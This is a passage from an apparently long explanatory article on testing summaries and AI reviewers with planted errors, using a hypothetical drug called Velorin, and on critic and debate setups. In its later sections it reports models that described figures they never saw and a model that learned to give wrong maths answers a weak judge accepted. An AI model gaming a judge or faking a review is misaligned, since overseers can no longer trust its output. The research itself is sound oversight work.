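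4. A second group reads for information and answers takeaway questions after every summary, without any request to look for errors. Some readers get the clean version of a given summary and others a distorted one, chosen at random.

The two groups have to be separate because Ye and colleagues' review of repetition suggests that asking people to judge each statement makes them less gullible. The takeaway questions should also cover several subjects and allow the answer "the summary doesn't say", so that a question about deaths doesn't alert readers to what is missing.

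With 500 people in the first group and four kinds of distortion, each kind would get 125 readings, enough to measure a hit rate of 50% to within about 9 points. The same people would also produce 9,500 readings of clean summaries. If they wrongly flagged 2% of these, they would raise 190 false alarms. Researchers should report false alarms beside the hit rate, because a group that flagged everything would catch every error.

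The size of the second group depends on how small a distortion researchers want to detect. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers need about 565 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. They would need far fewer to detect a 50-point distortion like Version C's.

The results for the four Velorin summaries might look like this:

| Version | False belief | After clean summary | After distorted summary | Distortion | Severity weight | Weighted distortion |
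|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nausea is rare | 10% | 80% | 70 points | 1 | 70 |
| B | The sponsor chose the symptom score before seeing data | 15% | 75% | 60 points | 3 | 180 |
| C | Velorin prevents deaths | 20% | 70% | 50 points | 5 | 250 |
| D | Velorin cures everyone | 1% | 6% | 5 points | 10 | 50 |

In this example, Version D's claim of a universal cure would be the most dangerous to believe, but it does the least damage per reader because hardly anyone accepts it. Version C does the most damage per reader, even though all of its claims are supported. To estimate an assistant's total harm, researchers would multiply each weighted distortion by how often the assistant makes that kind of error.

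The ranking depends on the weights, which are partly a value judgment. If the experts also gave B a weight of 5, its weighted distortion would be 300 and it would overtake C. Researchers should therefore also publish the unweighted distortions and show how the ranking changes under other reasonable weights.

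## Automated reviewers and planted errors

An AI model can compare a summary with its source in seconds, so it might find errors that people miss or have no time to look for. To test this, researchers plant errors at known places in a text and count how many the model reports. In the latest tests, the best models found most of the planted errors in scientific papers. They are worse at detecting missing information, and many older or smaller models readily accept conclusions that a text only suggests.

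### Why the test needs clean copies

Planted errors alone measure only the hit rate. To measure false alarms too, researchers need clean copies, which have no planted errors. Suppose a model reads Version A of the Velorin summary, which puts nausea at 2% instead of 12%, and comments that the nausea figure looks doubtful. If it makes the same comment on the correct summary, it has not detected the error.

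False alarms also determine how much work an automated reviewer saves. Suppose one claim in fifty is false, and a model flags 70% of the false claims and 2% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 14 of the 20 errors and about 20 true claims. At three minutes per claim, someone who looks up only those 34 claims spends about seven minutes per error found, while someone who looks up all 1,000 spends two and a half hours per error. If the model flagged 20% of the true claims, looking up the flagged claims would take 45 minutes per error found.

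Real papers complicate the test because they contain mistakes of their own. A comment on a copy without planted errors may be a false alarm or may identify a genuine mistake, so someone has to check it. Researchers also have to make sure a reviewer could find each planted error, for example by leaving the correct figure in a table elsewhere in the paper.

### Which errors models find

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of Korean code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review the pieces. Each piece contained one error of each of five types. The ranges in the table cover four ways of running the review, such as asking for it in the conversation that produced the text or in a new one.

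| Type of error | Share found |
|---|---|
| Factual, such as crediting a technology to the wrong company | 40–50% |
| Internal contradiction | 31–37% |
| Important information missing | 13–20% |
| Wording that the audience could misread | 12–19% |
| Contextual, meaning that something would not work in its intended setting | 9–18% |

These rates are probably too low. A program matched comments to planted errors by location and keywords, so it could miss a correct comment that used different words, especially an English comment on an error in Korean text. The test also had no copies without planted errors. Between 68% and 79% of the model's comments matched no planted error, and nobody knows how many of those were false alarms.

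Song also found that a second review worked better in a new conversation than in the original one, but it was not clearly better than a single review in the original conversation. An earlier version of the paper reported that it was, but the advantage disappeared after Song excluded one set of reviews with unverifiable records and averaged the remaining runs.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to an AI conference and checked that each was detectable. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. Adding a sentence that told them to cross-check numbers, tables and figures raised this to 22.2%.

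In ordinary reviews, neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls as a network gets deeper when the paper's tables show it rising. Half of the reviews the models wrote without access to the figures described those figures anyway, so a review can sound thorough even when the model has not checked anything.

Alharbi tried the cross-checking instruction only on papers with planted errors. We therefore can't tell whether it made the models better at distinguishing errors from correct statements or just more critical of everything, as some warnings make human readers. Both models were also well behind the frontier, so the low rates are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

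### Newer models

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested much stronger models and included clean copies. They took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and made three altered copies of each. The altered copies contained 357 errors in total, normally four per copy, with one each in the citations, the calculations, the mathematics and the general text.

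The researchers gave each model either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions. The table also includes Skepthical, a reviewing system they built from several models.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
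| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |
| Skepthical | – | 71% | – | 77% |

The best of these rates are far above Alharbi's, although the errors also differed. Newer models have come out since, so the best current systems may do better.

Zubeldia and colleagues also graded the errors as subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle error might be a figure in the abstract that differs from the main text in the second decimal place, while a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. Nearly every system found more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones, as did the readers in Nahar and colleagues' study. The three strongest systems still found 57 to 73% of the subtle errors. No people reviewed the same papers, so this test cannot show whether the models found errors that a human referee would have missed.

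Most of the models' objections to the clean copies held up. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and the judges rejected only three as clearly false. For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections were false, but the share reached 23% for one model on the machine learning papers. Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

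These percentages are shares of the objections, not of the correct statements in the papers, so they are not false alarm rates in the sense of signal detection theory. Most of the judges were also AI models. A person checked the judging on only one paper, and only for planted errors. If the judges and the reviewers had the same blind spots, the results would look better than they should.

Access to sources helped only when the system used them. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. The coding agent Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did, much like the participants in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment who never clicked on a link. Skepthical did not have this lead in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned more of that field's literature.

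### Missing information

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting important sentences as well as inserting mistakes. The best system, GPT-5.5, then found 71 errors. Together, the systems found 93, because different models tended to miss different errors.

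The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, readers cannot rule out that the researchers reported only the results they liked. Version C of the Velorin summary, which leaves out the deaths, poses a similar problem, but a reviewer who has the trial record can check the summary against it, while Litvak's systems had only the altered papers.

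Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, to find its 71 errors. The eleven systems in the published ranking made more than 3,600 comments in total, so combining their reviews to find more errors would leave a great deal to read, even after removing duplicates.

A system that makes fewer comments is easier to use but may find fewer errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) attributes the low detection rates of two systems to the fact that they list only the five to ten most important problems in each paper. Such a system may be working well if the planted errors it leaves out are minor.

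### Conclusions that no statement supports

A reviewer can also fail by drawing a false conclusion from true statements. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sets of truthful posts about news events. Each set suggested a rumour that none of the posts established. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time.

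Most of the models were small or old, and the newest included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the best models of late 2026 may do better. The result still goes further than FActScore's failure to detect the false event orders in MontageLie, because these models read all the posts together and accepted conclusions that did not follow from them.

Asking a model five times and taking the majority answer helped little. Models still accepted 60 to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. All five runs received the same posts, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

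A simple check worked better. A program checked whether each post, if accurate, would establish the conclusion. For example, posts about delayed flights and crowded terminals might suggest that an airport has closed, but only something like an official closure notice would establish it. If the posts strongly suggested a conclusion but none would establish it, the model received a warning. The model could also answer "uncertain". This raised the accuracy of four models' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

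Some of that gain probably came from general caution. The test contained 158 rumours and 80 true conclusions, so a model that rejected everything would have been right 66% of the time. With the check, the four models were right 68 to 77% of the time when the posts used fictional names, and less often with real names.

The check also processes one post at a time, and it found direct support in only 39% of the sets with true conclusions. In a correct Velorin summary, a reader can infer from claims 5 and 6 together that the sponsor had seen interim data when it changed the main outcome. Neither claim is enough alone, so the check could flag a true conclusion. It would be more useful for Version B, where it could show that no sentence states that the sponsor chose the symptom score before seeing any data.

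#### When a false detail raises the score

Adding a false detail to a correct description can raise its automatic score. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. If a photo shows a dog standing on grass, "a dog" should score higher than "a dog on a skateboard". On one set of photos, CLIP gave the correct shorter caption the higher score only 34.0% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This fell to 27.8% when the false detail was about how two things were related.

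Kargi and colleagues explain that CLIP learns to match whole captions to images, and that this training does little to make it get each part right. They trained a version to prefer correct parts of captions over slightly altered ones, and its accuracy rose to 76.4%. CLIP cannot reason about claims as a language model can, so the result is mainly a reason not to use overall similarity to check facts.

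### Written critiques

Even an imperfect reviewer may help the person who makes the final decision. Given a comment such as "the trial record gives 12% for nausea, not 2%", that person can quickly check one claim instead of searching through twelve.

OpenAI researchers tested this idea on code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of other models' answers. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT, and then other contractors, CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT tried to find them. Both models found substantially more of the bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each task.

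This is direct evidence that models can find errors that people miss. If anything, the test was difficult for the models, because the contractors who inserted the bugs were asked to choose ones that an AI critic sometimes missed. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless. But McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that other people might have outperformed the models, since some of these contractors lacked the specialist knowledge they needed.

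The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques contained more of these false reports. Contractors working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but made fewer false reports. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by filtering out false reports.

### One adviser or two

Someone who asks an assistant a question usually hears only one side. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

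*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about stories that the advisers could read but the human judges could not. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects.

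| Study | Judges correct without help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% (adviser), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (adviser), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

People did better after a debate in all three studies. The third is the weakest evidence because, judging by its percentages, it had only 80 people in the adviser group and 92 in the debate group. The improvement within the debate group was statistically significant, but the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance.

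Rahman and colleagues found that when judges started with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% of their final answers were still right. A second adviser gives people a reason to keep a correct belief. Among judges with mainstream views, a right answer became wrong in 23% of sessions with one adviser and 9% of sessions with a debate.

Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one that a model rated most convincing. With AI judges, accuracy fell as a single adviser became more persuasive. In debates, accuracy rose, because persuasiveness helped the model with the right answer more than its opponent. Training an assistant on approval may therefore be less dangerous if another model has an incentive to point out its mistakes.

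### When debate fails

Debates do not reliably help AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after debates, though that change could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a coding or logic problem, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was right. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

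In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Because these problems occurred together, the experiment cannot show which matters more, and five combinations are too few for a general rule. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

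A critic can also learn to persuade a judge without being right. For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained a model to solve maths problems by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. But in early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for careful explanation.

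All of these debates began with a specific answer in dispute. A reader of Version A does not know that the nausea figure is wrong, so a critic would first have to find the error. Version C could be even harder, because two models arguing about whether Velorin eases symptoms might both leave out the deaths, since neither would need to mention them to win.
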